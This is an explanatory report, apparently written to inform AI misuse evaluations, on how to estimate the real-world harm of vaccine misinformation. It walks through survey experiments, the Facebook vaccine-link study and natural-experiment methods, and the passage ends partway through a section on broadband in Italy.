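# Measuring the Real-World Harm of Health Misinformation to Set Its Weight in AI Misuse Evaluations

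## The question and the chain of estimates needed to answer it

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about diseases, medicines, vaccines and other health topics. The problem is old. The US Food and Drug Administration in its present form grew out of the response to false claims about drugs and food additives after 1906, according to *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by a committee of the National Academies, the main US advisory body on science. Language models have made such claims very easy to write. The companies and government institutes that test AI systems for misuse now have to decide how seriously to take health misinformation compared with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That depends on how much harm false health claims do and how much AI would add.

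An assessor can find out in a few minutes whether a model will write a convincing false article about a vaccine, but that result alone doesn't show how many people the article would hurt. For it to cause harm, someone has to publish it, parents have to come across it, some of them have to skip an appointment they would otherwise have kept, and an unvaccinated child has to be exposed to the virus. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, notes that misuse in general often requires a chain of tasks to cause harm, and that a model helps with only some of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the risk itself.

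Many false claims fail at an early step in the chain. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items with confirmed or suspected AI involvement that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated. For each item, they asked whether the claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motive to act on it. They found no potential for harm, or very little, in 66 of the 112. In 24 of these cases too few people believed the claim, in 19 the topic was trivial, in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate, and in the other six the believers had no way or no reason to act. These are judgements about potential harm, and fact-checkers choose what they check, so the proportions cannot be generalised to all AI-made falsehoods.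 Only ten of the 112 items concerned health.

### Terms

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intention of those who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation spread by people who know it is false or misleading. The National Academies committee also treats disinformation as a type of misinformation, but Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues use "misinformation" only for claims whose spreaders do not know they are false. The distinction matters little for the size of the harm, since a reader who turns down a vaccine runs the same risk whether or not the author was sincere. It matters more for judging who might misuse an AI system.

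Vaccine-skeptical content is anything that makes vaccines look harmful or useless, whether or not its facts are true. The best-known example is a *Chicago Tribune* story from early 2021 about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) points out that the headline was technically accurate but implied a cause for which there was no evidence at the time. The paper defines misinformation as anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", which includes this headline. A fact-checker looking for false statements would pass it, and an assessor who tests only whether a model will write falsehoods would also miss this kind of content.

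Intention is what people say they will do about a vaccine, usually in a survey, while uptake is the share of a group that is vaccinated. Most researchers measure intention, which they can do in an afternoon.

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how, and with what harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which calls it a threat profile, asks developers to identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the AI model is relevant to, and the resulting harm. For vaccines, one threat model might describe a small group without medical training that wants to lower measles vaccination in one region and uses an AI model to write and translate articles for local Facebook groups. A state agency with its own writers and thousands of accounts would need a separate threat model, because the AI model would save it labour it could already afford.

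Baseline risk is the harm expected from an activity without AI, and uplift is the increase that comes from using AI. Many policy documents call uplift "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for estimating marginal risk and includes disinformation among the dangers that already existed without openly released models. Vaccine scares long predate language models, so the baseline for health misinformation is well above zero.

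### Counterfactuals, random assignment and natural experiments

Anyone who says that an article prevented a thousand vaccinations is comparing the world in which people read it with a world in which they did not. The second world, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened without the misinformation or the AI system, and nobody can observe it. If parents read a false article and their child then goes without a vaccine, the article prevented a vaccination only if they would otherwise have had the child vaccinated. Some parents would have refused anyway. Others wanted the vaccine but had no transport to the clinic, which is one of the obstacles that the National Academies committee gives as a reason why people's behaviour does not always match their beliefs.

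Comparing people who believe misinformation with people who do not is a poor way to measure the harm it causes. *Psychosocial and Social Security Risks Linked to Vaccine Misinformation in Romania*, a 2026 survey study, links belief in misinformation to lower acceptance of vaccines, but cautions that a survey taken at one time cannot establish cause. A long-standing distrust of doctors could produce both the belief and the refusal. Behaviour can also influence belief. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which is consistent with some people acting first and then finding reasons.

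Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign each participant to read either the false article or something harmless. Distrust, income, distance from a clinic and unmeasured factors are then spread about equally across both groups, so the group that read the harmless text shows roughly what the other group would have done without the false article. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the article caused the difference. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, in which a single piece of true or false information made no significant difference.

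Such trials have limits, several of which the National Academies committee describes. Few exist because deliberately showing people falsehoods raises ethical problems. A trial gives an average effect, and an average near zero can hide a small minority who change their behaviour a great deal. One reading in a laboratory also cannot reproduce years of repeated exposure, which the committee compares to water dripping on a rock. Most importantly here, none of the 64 laboratory trials of health misinformation in a review the committee cites directly measured health behaviour, though about half found some effect on knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

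To estimate effects on behaviour, researchers often have to rely on natural experiments, which are events outside their control that expose some groups more than others and so allow a causal comparison. Suppose a false story about a vaccine gets heavy news coverage in one region and very little in another. If uptake had followed the same trend in both regions for years and then fell only in the region with heavy coverage, the story is the likely cause. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study of this general kind from Italy, which found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine reduced childhood immunisation.

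The weak point is the assumption that nothing else set the groups apart at the same time. Samoa shows how badly that assumption can fail. According to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*, two Samoan children died in July 2018 after MMR vaccination because nurses had mistakenly diluted the vaccine with curare, a paralysing drug, instead of water. Campaigners on Facebook urged parents not to vaccinate, coverage fell to 31%, and the measles outbreak that began in September 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people. The paper blames the campaigners for the fall in coverage, but the two children's deaths alone gave parents reason to be frightened. Without a comparison group that lived through those deaths but missed the online campaign, researchers cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall in coverage the campaign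 caused.

### The chain as a formula

In words, the chain runs from exposure to a change in vaccination, and from there to disease. As a formula:

**Baseline harm = people exposed × change in the probability of vaccination per exposed person × expected harm per lost vaccination**

The change counts as a positive number when the probability falls. The first two factors multiplied together give the number of lost vaccinations, and the third turns that number into illness or death, including illness that the unvaccinated person passes on to others. What AI adds comes from working out the product twice:

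**Uplift = harm with AI − harm without AI**

Murray and colleagues build their risk models in much the same way, multiplying the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the size of the harm. They intend the method to cover harmful manipulation, the category in which several AI safety frameworks place influence on beliefs and behaviour. However, they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they do not claim that it works for harm that spreads diffusely through cascading effects over time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the field has no consensus on best practice. The formula is best treated as a way to lay out the evidence and show what is missing.

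In a hypothetical example, a false article about a childhood vaccine reaches a million parents. It makes each parent 0.1 percentage points less likely to have a child vaccinated, and one in every 500 missed vaccinations leads to a hospital admission.

| Assumption | Parents exposed | Fall in probability of vaccination | Admissions per lost vaccination | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1 in 500 | 2 |
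| True fall is ten times smaller | 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |
| Assessor uses the fall in intention | 1,000,000 | 5 points | 1 in 500 | 100 |
| AI widens the audience by a fifth | 1,200,000 | 0.1 points | 1 in 500 | 2.4 |

Because the formula multiplies three factors, an error in any one of them throws the result off by the same proportion. If the middle factor is ten times too high, the estimate of admissions will be ten times too high, even if the other two are exact. If all three factors are three times too high, the estimate will be 27 times too high. Murray and colleagues deal with this by giving each factor a range instead of a single value, using a computer to draw from the ranges many times, and reporting the spread of the results.

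The third row shows the mistake that readers of the published evidence are most likely to make. Suppose a large, careful trial correctly finds that the article lowers stated intention by five points. If only one in fifty of those lost intentions becomes a lost vaccination, the true answer is still two admissions, and if none does, it is zero. Adding participants would make the five-point estimate more precise, but it would not show how many lost intentions become lost vaccinations. Measured effects tend to shrink at later steps in the chain. Van der Linden and colleagues describe the effects of misinformation as typically very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes and small on intentions. On harmful behaviour, the National Academies committee concludes that misinformation plays a part, but that a direct causal link "has not been definitively established".

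Exposure has to be estimated as carefully as persuasion, because ranking content by persuasiveness alone can put the less harmful content first. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two measures for vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021, in a study summarised in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view but drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. The researchers estimated that unflagged vaccine-skeptical content lowered intentions to vaccinate 46 times as much as the flagged posts did.

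In the last row of the table, the uplift is 0.4 admissions, the difference between 2.4 and 2. If the group would have hired a writer without AI, produced an equally persuasive article and reached the same million parents, the uplift would be zero, even though the AI-written article had caused two hospital admissions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift that also apply fairly well to vaccine misinformation. Efficacy uplift would be a more persuasive article, and volume uplift would be more articles reaching more people. Target uplift, which in cybersecurity means reaching larger and better-defended victims, would here mean finding parents who are still undecided, or places where a missed vaccination does the most harm.

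The formula uses averages, which can mislead when the factors depend on one another. If the people who see most vaccine-skeptical content have already decided against vaccines, the content can prevent few further vaccinations among them. An effect measured on the general public would then overstate the effect on the actual audience.

### Why vaccination is the main test case

Vaccination is the health behaviour for which all three factors have at least some data. Health services record the doses they give, so researchers can compare uptake in each district before and after a scare. Doctors know a good deal about what follows when uptake falls, especially for measles, which caused outbreaks in the United States again in 2026. Researchers can also study past scares, such as those caused by false claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by false claims about a polio vaccination campaign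 in Nigeria in the early 2000s.

Health misinformation that isn't about vaccines can also do harm. The National Academies committee notes that cancer patients who believe false claims about treatments may delay or refuse effective therapy, suffer toxic effects from an alternative, or lose money on it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research on people with HIV in Tanzania who took their antiretroviral drugs less reliably after seeking a cure from a healer. Poisoning by a false remedy is the simplest case, because it harms the person who swallows the remedy, often within hours.

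The same kind of chain can describe these cases, with the probability of taking the remedy or refusing the treatment in the middle and the harm per such act at the end, but the values would be different. Refusing cancer treatment may be far more dangerous to the patient than missing a vaccine dose is to a child, but it doesn't expose anyone else to infection. Records are also poorer, because a hospital seldom learns why a patient stayed away. An estimate based on vaccination omits all of this harm, and vaccination data cannot be used to estimate its size.

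## Estimating how exposure changes the intention to vaccinate

Researchers have rarely measured the formula's middle factor, the fall in the probability of vaccination for each person exposed. Some of the best-known estimates of harm start instead from changes in people's stated intention to vaccinate.

### How a survey experiment works

Researchers usually recruit participants through an online panel, a company that pays people to answer surveys. They first ask each person how they feel about the vaccine. They then randomly assign people to see either the item being tested, laid out like a news headline or social media post, or something harmless. Everyone then answers the same question about whether they plan to get vaccinated. Before participants leave, the researchers debrief them by explaining which items were false and why.

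People who guess what a study is about may adjust their answers, so de Saint Laurent and colleagues tried to hide the purpose of their experiments. They told participants that the study concerned reactions to coronavirus news. Each person in the misinformation groups saw one invented headline and two true, neutral ones. One invented headline claimed that a former Pfizer employee had been in a fatal crash just before exposing the vaccine's dangers. Participants then rated the statement "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), in a list with other items about exercise, screen time and giving to charity.

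### Why two sets of trials disagree

In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed 8,000 people in the UK and the US. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that 3,000 people in each country saw false posts that had circulated widely that summer, while 1,000 others saw factual information about a vaccine. Beforehand, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After people saw the false posts, those shares fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US.

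De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three experiments in June and July 2021 and found no fall in the intention to vaccinate after people saw anti-vaccine headlines. In the first, which had 1,269 unvaccinated participants, those who saw an invented anti-vaccine headline scored 4.99 on the seven-point intention scale, and those who saw only neutral news scored 4.96. The second experiment used true headlines, including one about rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the unfavourable ones made no significant difference either. In the third, some participants saw the same invented headline twice, about three days apart. Those who saw an anti-vaccine headline twice rated it as more accurate than did those who saw it once (2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale), but they were no less willing to get vaccinated.

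The way each team summarised the answers could explain much of the disagreement. Loomba's team counted the people who gave the firmest answer, while de Saint Laurent's team compared average scores. If six people in every hundred moved from 7 to 6 on the seven-point scale, the share giving the top answer would fall by six percentage points, but the average score would fall by only 0.06. The first of the 2021 experiments had about 420 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.3 on the difference between two groups, so it would very probably have missed a shift of 0.06.

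Lack of precision is a weaker explanation for the third experiment, where intention to vaccinate was higher among people who had seen anti-vaccine headlines. After adjustment for prior opinions, they averaged 4.75, against 4.51 for those who had seen only neutral news. The researchers suggest that any mention of vaccines may have prompted people to think about getting one, or that the anti-vaccine claims backfired. They treat the increase as unreliable, but it is not evidence of a decrease that the experiment failed to detect.

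Loomba's participants also saw more misinformation, five false posts compared with one false headline shown once or twice in de Saint Laurent's trial. Dividing Loomba's British result by five gives about 1.2 percentage points per post, but this assumes that the effects of separate posts add up, which the trial did not test.

De Saint Laurent and colleagues also criticise the questions in the earlier trial. After each of the five posts, Loomba's team asked participants whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated, whether they agreed with it and whether they trusted it. Repeating these questions five times may have suggested an answer. A separate problem is that the comparison group saw factual posts about a vaccine. If those posts made people more inclined to get vaccinated, any estimate measured against that group would include this increase as well as the decrease caused by the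 misinformation.

Timing may also matter. In September 2020 people were asked about a vaccine that did not yet exist, and about 30% in both countries were unsure but leaning towards yes. By June 2021 most people had heard months of argument about real vaccines. In de Saint Laurent's first experiment, participants who had earlier said they were against the vaccines averaged about 1.8 on the scale and those in favour about 6.6, so many were already near one end of it. Neutral participants could have shifted in either direction, but they averaged 4.40 after an anti-vaccine headline and 4.37 in the control group. This is weak evidence because each group had only about 140 people.

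The samples also differed. The 2021 participants were about 28 on average and were still unvaccinated when many people in their countries had been vaccinated. Because the two sets of trials differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. For the formula, a fall of one or two points after a single item is consistent with Loomba's result and the first 2021 experiment, but not easily with the third.

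### What 64 trials show together

The 64 laboratory trials mentioned earlier come from a systematic review by Schmid, Altay and Scherer, *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation*. The reviewers searched the literature in May 2022 and kept only trials that compared misinformation with no information or with something unrelated. They excluded trials whose only comparison group had read facts or corrections, because a difference could then come from either message. The remaining trials had 37,552 participants and covered climate change as well as conventional health topics. Some trials tested several items, so the reviewers had 82 tests to analyse.

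In 40 of the 82 tests, or 49%, exposure damaged at least one thing that comes before behaviour, such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions. This figure is easy to misread as the share of tests in which people became less willing to act. Only 31 tests measured intentions, and the results there were weaker:

| Effect on intention | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Less willing to do the healthy thing | 7 |
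| No significant effect | 15 |
| Mixed results | 6 |
| More willing to do the healthy thing | 3 |

One of the seven results comes from an experiment in which American adults read about a vaccine conspiracy and then said whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child with an imaginary vaccine. In one of the three results in the opposite direction, German health workers became more likely to recommend some COVID-19 vaccines after seeing anti-vaccination misinformation.

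A count like this is a crude way to combine trials, because it treats an effect too small to detect as no effect. Most of the tests had fewer than the 620 participants needed to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small. On de Saint Laurent's scale, that would be about 0.4 of a point, several times the shift from six people in a hundred moving down a step. The count may also be too high, because researchers publish null results less often and a test that measures five outcomes has five chances to produce a false positive. Publication bias could not be ruled out, and many papers reporting effects in subgroups did not explain how they dealt with false positives.

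In a 2025 review of the field, van der Linden and colleagues call Loomba's result a "small decline". An assessor could reasonably start from a decline of one or two points per item, with a range that includes zero. But the effect depends a good deal on the item. In an earlier study, two members of de Saint Laurent's team showed invented COVID-19 stories to 3,746 people. One story, which claimed that a contact-tracing app was being used to monitor people, lowered intentions to download the app by 5%. A vaccine conspiracy story had no significant effect on vaccination intentions.

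### Why no trial has measured vaccination

Only two of the 82 tests measured behaviour. In one, people were less likely to sign an environmental petition after seeing climate misinformation. In the other, vaccine misinformation did not change whether people wrote a comment in reply. Schmid and colleagues attribute the narrow range of outcomes measured in such trials to logistical and ethical challenges.

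To measure how a falsehood affects vaccination itself, researchers would have to show it to people and then wait weeks or months to see who got vaccinated. If they debriefed participants straight away, the exposed and control groups would both know the truth, which would spoil the comparison. If they delayed the debriefing, some participants might go without a vaccine because of the study and fall ill, or infect people who had never agreed to take part. Such a trial is harder to justify the more harmful the misinformation is. Asking participants about an imaginary child avoids this danger, but researchers then can't observe whether people actually vaccinate.

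Detecting small effects would also require very large trials. If 70% of the control group would get vaccinated, a trial needs about 33,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. Each group would then be nearly as large as all 64 trials combined. Detecting a fall of 0.1 points, the figure in the earlier hypothetical example, would take more than three million people per group.

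Researchers can run much larger experiments when the message is meant to help, because no ethics committee would approve anti-vaccine advertising on the same scale. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 819 randomised experiments with Facebook and Instagram advertisements that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. Public health organisations had spent about $40 million on the campaigns.

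Most other research on the question is observational. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found 91 observational studies and only 11 that tested an intervention. In a newer review, *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, sixteen of the studies linking media use to vaccine acceptance were surveys taken at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Natural experiments on vaccine uptake come closer to the missing trial.

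### The Facebook study

In May 2024, *Science* published Allen, Watts and Rand's study of vaccine-related links on Facebook. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the method in detail.

The researchers began with two survey experiments, with 18,725 American participants in total. In the first, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated before and after seeing it. Seeing a single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by age, gender, party, vaccination status or initial intentions, but it varied substantially from item to item.

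The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine-related articles that Facebook users had shared widely. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it made the vaccine look harmful or helpful to a person's health. The degree to which a headline made the vaccine look harmful was the only feature that consistently predicted its effect on intentions to vaccinate. False headlines tended to lower intentions more, but this difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how harmful the headline made the vaccine look.

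This pattern across headlines is more reliable than the result for any single headline. If each participant saw one item, as in the first experiment, the 10,122 participants would average at most about 112 per article across the 90 articles, far too few to measure an effect of a point or two.

The researchers then estimated the effect of untested headlines. They identified 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that appeared in the first three months of 2021 and that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. They used the results for the 130 tested headlines, along with crowd ratings and language-processing software, to predict how much each link would lower or raise intentions to vaccinate.

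Finally, they weighted each prediction by the link's number of views, using data that Facebook had released, and divided the total by about 233 million US users. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre, says that links fact-checkers had flagged lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

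The gap comes from a difference in exposure. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users. The loss of 0.05 points per user therefore works out at roughly 1.3 points per view, close to the average in the first experiment. The *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died had 54.9 million views on its own, according to MIT Sloan.

Exposure was low partly because Facebook pushed flagged links down in users' feeds, so the 0.05 points measure the harm that remained after moderation. On a platform without moderation, the same falsehoods might have reached many more people.

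### Why reach can outweigh persuasion

Two invented items illustrate the trade-off between effect size and reach. A false post lowers intention by 1.5 points and reaches a million people, while a mildly alarming news story lowers it by only 0.3 points but reaches 50 million.

| Item | Fall in intention | People reached | Lost intentions | Lost vaccinations if half follow through | Lost vaccinations if one in fifty does |
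|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False post | 1.5 points | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 | 300 |
| Alarming news story | 0.3 points | 50,000,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 | 3,000 |

The news story does ten times as much damage as the false post in every column, if lost intentions turn into lost vaccinations at the same rate for both. It does more damage whenever it reaches more than five times as many people.

The weaker effect is also much harder to measure. Even after researchers adjust for prior opinions, answers like those in de Saint Laurent's surveys vary by about a quarter of the scale's length. With that much variation, a trial needs about 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of 1.5 points, and about 100,000 to detect a fall of 0.3. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant effect from the item with the weaker effect, even though that item is the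 more damaging one.

### The assumptions behind 3 million lost vaccinations

Allen and her colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated if they had not seen the skeptical content. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls the number a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". News reports have sometimes confused what the study measured with what it extrapolated. For example, Iyer (2024) writes in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that the unflagged content lowered "vaccination rates" by just over 2%, but the experiments measured intentions.

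A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people is about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. The estimate of 3 million lost vaccinations assumes that a little over half of those lost intentions became lost vaccinations. It also depends on several other assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A headline works as well in a Facebook feed as in a survey | Survey participants have to look at it, while Facebook users can scroll past | Too high |
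| Results for 130 headlines predict the effects of 13,206 links | Untested headlines may work differently | Either way |
| The effects of separate views add up | A tenth alarming story may change less than the first | Probably too high |
| Facebook viewers are as open to persuasion as survey participants | Skeptical stories may go mostly to people who have already decided | Too high |
| The effect lasts until the person could get vaccinated | Effects of a single message may fade | Too high |
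| A little over half of lost intentions become lost vaccinations for good | Some people waver and go anyway, or go later | Either way |
| Without the links, people would have seen something neutral | They could have met the same story on television or heard it from a friend | Too high |
| Viewers influence nobody else | People talk to their families about what they read | Too low |
| Only the links in the data had an effect | The data leave out videos, photos, text-only posts and links with few shares | Too low |

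The true number of lost vaccinations could be below 3 million, because several of the assumptions behind VaccineNation's estimate push it upwards. VaccineNation describes the result as a "lower bound" because the data cover only links, but this makes it a lower bound only on the amount of content.

Critics have focused on who sees the content. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, urges caution about drawing policy conclusions from the Facebook results, because problematic content often reaches people who are already convinced. Allen's first experiment is some evidence against this concern, since the effect did not vary significantly with people's initial intentions. But the experiment assigned posts at random, whereas on Facebook people's friends and past clicks help determine what they see. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite a study of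 Twitter during the 2016 US election in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news. If views of skeptical vaccine stories were even half as concentrated, a per-user average would be a poor description of what happened.

Repetition makes it even more doubtful that the effects of individual views can be added up. Van der Linden and colleagues note that people find a claim more believable each time they see it, with the largest increases in the first few exposures. But in de Saint Laurent's third experiment, seeing a headline twice raised belief without lowering intention, and participants' accuracy ratings for the false headlines barely correlated with their plans to get vaccinated. Two exposures are few compared with months on Facebook, and the researchers think the danger may lie in sustained contact. It remains unclear whether the tenth story affects intention less than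 the first, or whether intention changes only after many stories.

There is also little evidence on how quickly the effect fades. The survey experiments recorded intentions straight after exposure, but many Americans had to wait weeks or months for their turn to be vaccinated in early 2021. If the effect of a headline halved every week, a fall of 1.5 points would shrink to less than 0.1 after four weeks. The effect would then depend heavily on whether someone saw the headline on the morning of an appointment or a month earlier. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) faces a similar problem in applying to Twitter the result of a YouTube experiment, in which short videos taught people to recognise manipulative arguments. The paper has to assume that the effect survives the change of platform, that it lasts a full month, that people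 who are less susceptible to misinformation share proportionally less of it, and that they keep seeing as much content as before.

The step from intention to behaviour is just as uncertain. De Saint Laurent and colleagues describe stated intentions as strong but imperfect predictors of behaviour, citing research on drinking, health screening and environmental action. Such research mostly compares different people, and those with firm intentions do act on them more often. This doesn't show that lowering someone's intention with a headline lowers their chance of acting by the same amount. Someone who goes from "definitely" to "probably" after reading about a rare death may still go to the clinic when an employer or a grandmother insists, while a parent who was already wavering might skip the appointment after a much smaller change.

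People's decisions also affect one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that each individual settles independently, but are poorly suited to those that emerge from a whole social system. Vaccination is somewhere in between, because each person decides but can be influenced by others. For example, a mother who hears at the school gate that other parents are refusing may start to think of refusal as normal, and a survey experiment excludes that kind of influence by design.

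The estimate can fall substantially under assumptions that the published evidence does not rule out. Suppose, using invented values, that half the views went to people who had already decided, that half the effect had faded by the time people could get vaccinated, and that one in four of the remaining lost intentions became a lost vaccination. The 5.3 million lost intentions would then mean about 330,000 lost vaccinations. An assessor using the Facebook study should treat the 2.28 points as an estimate of the short-term effect on intentions and use wide ranges for the remaining assumptions.

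### Where to draw the line around misinformation

The total can change more with which content an assessor counts as misinformation than with any of these corrections. Content that fact-checkers flagged accounts for about 117,000 lost intentions to vaccinate, or some 65,000 lost vaccinations at the conversion rate the study implies. Adding the unflagged vaccine-skeptical stories raises the total to about 3 million lost vaccinations.

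Researchers often disagree about which kinds of content count as misinformation, according to a 2023 survey of 150 misinformation researchers reported by the Pulitzer Center. The Center also cites a 2020 study in which clearly fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. Zhao and colleagues found that the measured share of vaccine misinformation in general online data ranged from 0.1% to 41.3% across studies. Those studies also differed in platform, date and topic, so definitions probably explain only part of the range. A Scientific American article by the team behind the Facebook study argues that fake news in the narrow sense is a very small part of what leads people to false beliefs, and that a definition covering everything that misinforms people makes misinformation look common and influential.

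Fact-checkers cannot read everything, so they miss some false content. Websites with low credibility ratings drew 5.1% of the views in the Facebook data, about 17 times as many as flagged links did. If each of those views had lowered intentions as much as a view of a flagged link, they would account for about 1.8 million lost intentions to vaccinate. That estimate is very probably too high, because these sites also publish stories that don't attack vaccines, but the true figure for false content could still be well above 117,000.

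The broad definition has the opposite problem, because it includes stories that people had good reason to read. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers counted a story as vaccine-skeptical if it was not false and alluded to possible harm from the vaccine. A fair report about blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine would qualify. If someone read it and decided to wait for a different vaccine, that decision would count as a lost intention to vaccinate, even though it was a sensible response to a real risk. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* makes the related point that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and public institutions.

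Misleading presentation is harder to define than falsehood. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines* examines a widely shared article that presented its claims without adequate context. The paper calls such material "malinformation" and describes the category's boundary as unavoidably ambiguous. Most definitions would include the *Tribune* headline but would probably exclude one stating that a doctor had died, that the cause was unknown and that millions of others had taken the same vaccine safely.

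An AI misuse evaluation should keep separate totals for false claims, true claims presented misleadingly, and accurate reports of real risks. Its estimate of harm should include the first two, because someone who wants to lower vaccination can ask a model for either, but exclude accurate reports even when they lower uptake.

The total for misleading stories still needs careful interpretation, because most of the harm in the Facebook study was unintentional. The *Tribune* had a large readership and a story that people wanted to share. In the experiments, a headline from a mainstream outlet was not significantly more persuasive than one from a low-quality site, so the newspaper mainly contributed its audience. A small group using a language model could write a similar headline in seconds but would still have to get 50 million people to read it.

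## Estimating how online content changes vaccination itself

Researchers who use vaccination records don't have to make the doubtful inference from what people say to what they do. But anti-vaccine posts aren't distributed across towns at random, and towns where people share many of them may also differ from other towns in income, politics and trust in doctors. The strongest studies address this with either difference-in-differences or instrumental variables.

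### Finding a comparison in the records

Difference-in-differences compares how much two places change. For example, it could compare a region with widespread broadband to one with very little when a vaccine scare breaks out in their country.

| | Uptake before the scare | Uptake after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with widespread broadband | 92% | 86% | −6 points |
| Region with little broadband | 90% | 88% | −2 points |

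Uptake in the second region fell two points, which is roughly how far it would have fallen in the first without the online part of the scare. The other four points of the first region's fall are the estimated effect of online exposure. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that uptake in both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the first region also closed half its clinics that year, the four points would include the effect of the closures. Researchers can check whether uptake in the two regions moved together in earlier years, but not whether it would have done so in the year of the scare without the online exposure.

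An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes people's exposure to online content but has no other link to whether they vaccinate. For example, heavy rain might damage telephone cables in one of two groups of similar towns and slow the spread of broadband there. Suppose 30% of households in the wet towns have broadband and vaccination uptake is 90%, while in the dry towns 50% have broadband and uptake is 89%. A 20-point difference in broadband then goes with a one-point difference in uptake, so each extra percentage point of broadband lowers uptake by an estimated 0.05 points.

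This estimate is right only if rain affects vaccination through broadband alone. If rain also kept some parents away from the clinic and lowered uptake in the wet towns by half a point, the true effect would be 0.075, which is 50% larger than the estimate. The error grows when the instrument is weak. If rain had changed broadband by only five points, the same half point would have shifted the estimate by 0.1, twice the original figure.

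### Broadband as a measure of exposure

In March 2012 a court in Rimini awarded compensation to an Italian family after accepting that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. Google searches in Italy for "vaccines" together with "autism" rose by 600%. In *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019) examined whether vaccination then fell further in the regions where more households could get broadband. The national share of households that could get broadband rose from 15% to 76% between 2006 and 2016, at a pace that depended on old telephone lines and mountainous terrain. The researchers argue that the spread of broadband therefore had little to do with local demand for the internet.

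After the ruling, each additional 10 percentage points of broadband coverage was associated with MMR uptake that was 1.44 percentage points lower. The data cover only 21 areas and about 215 yearly observations, and the uncertainty range for the estimate is roughly 0.4 to 2.5 points.

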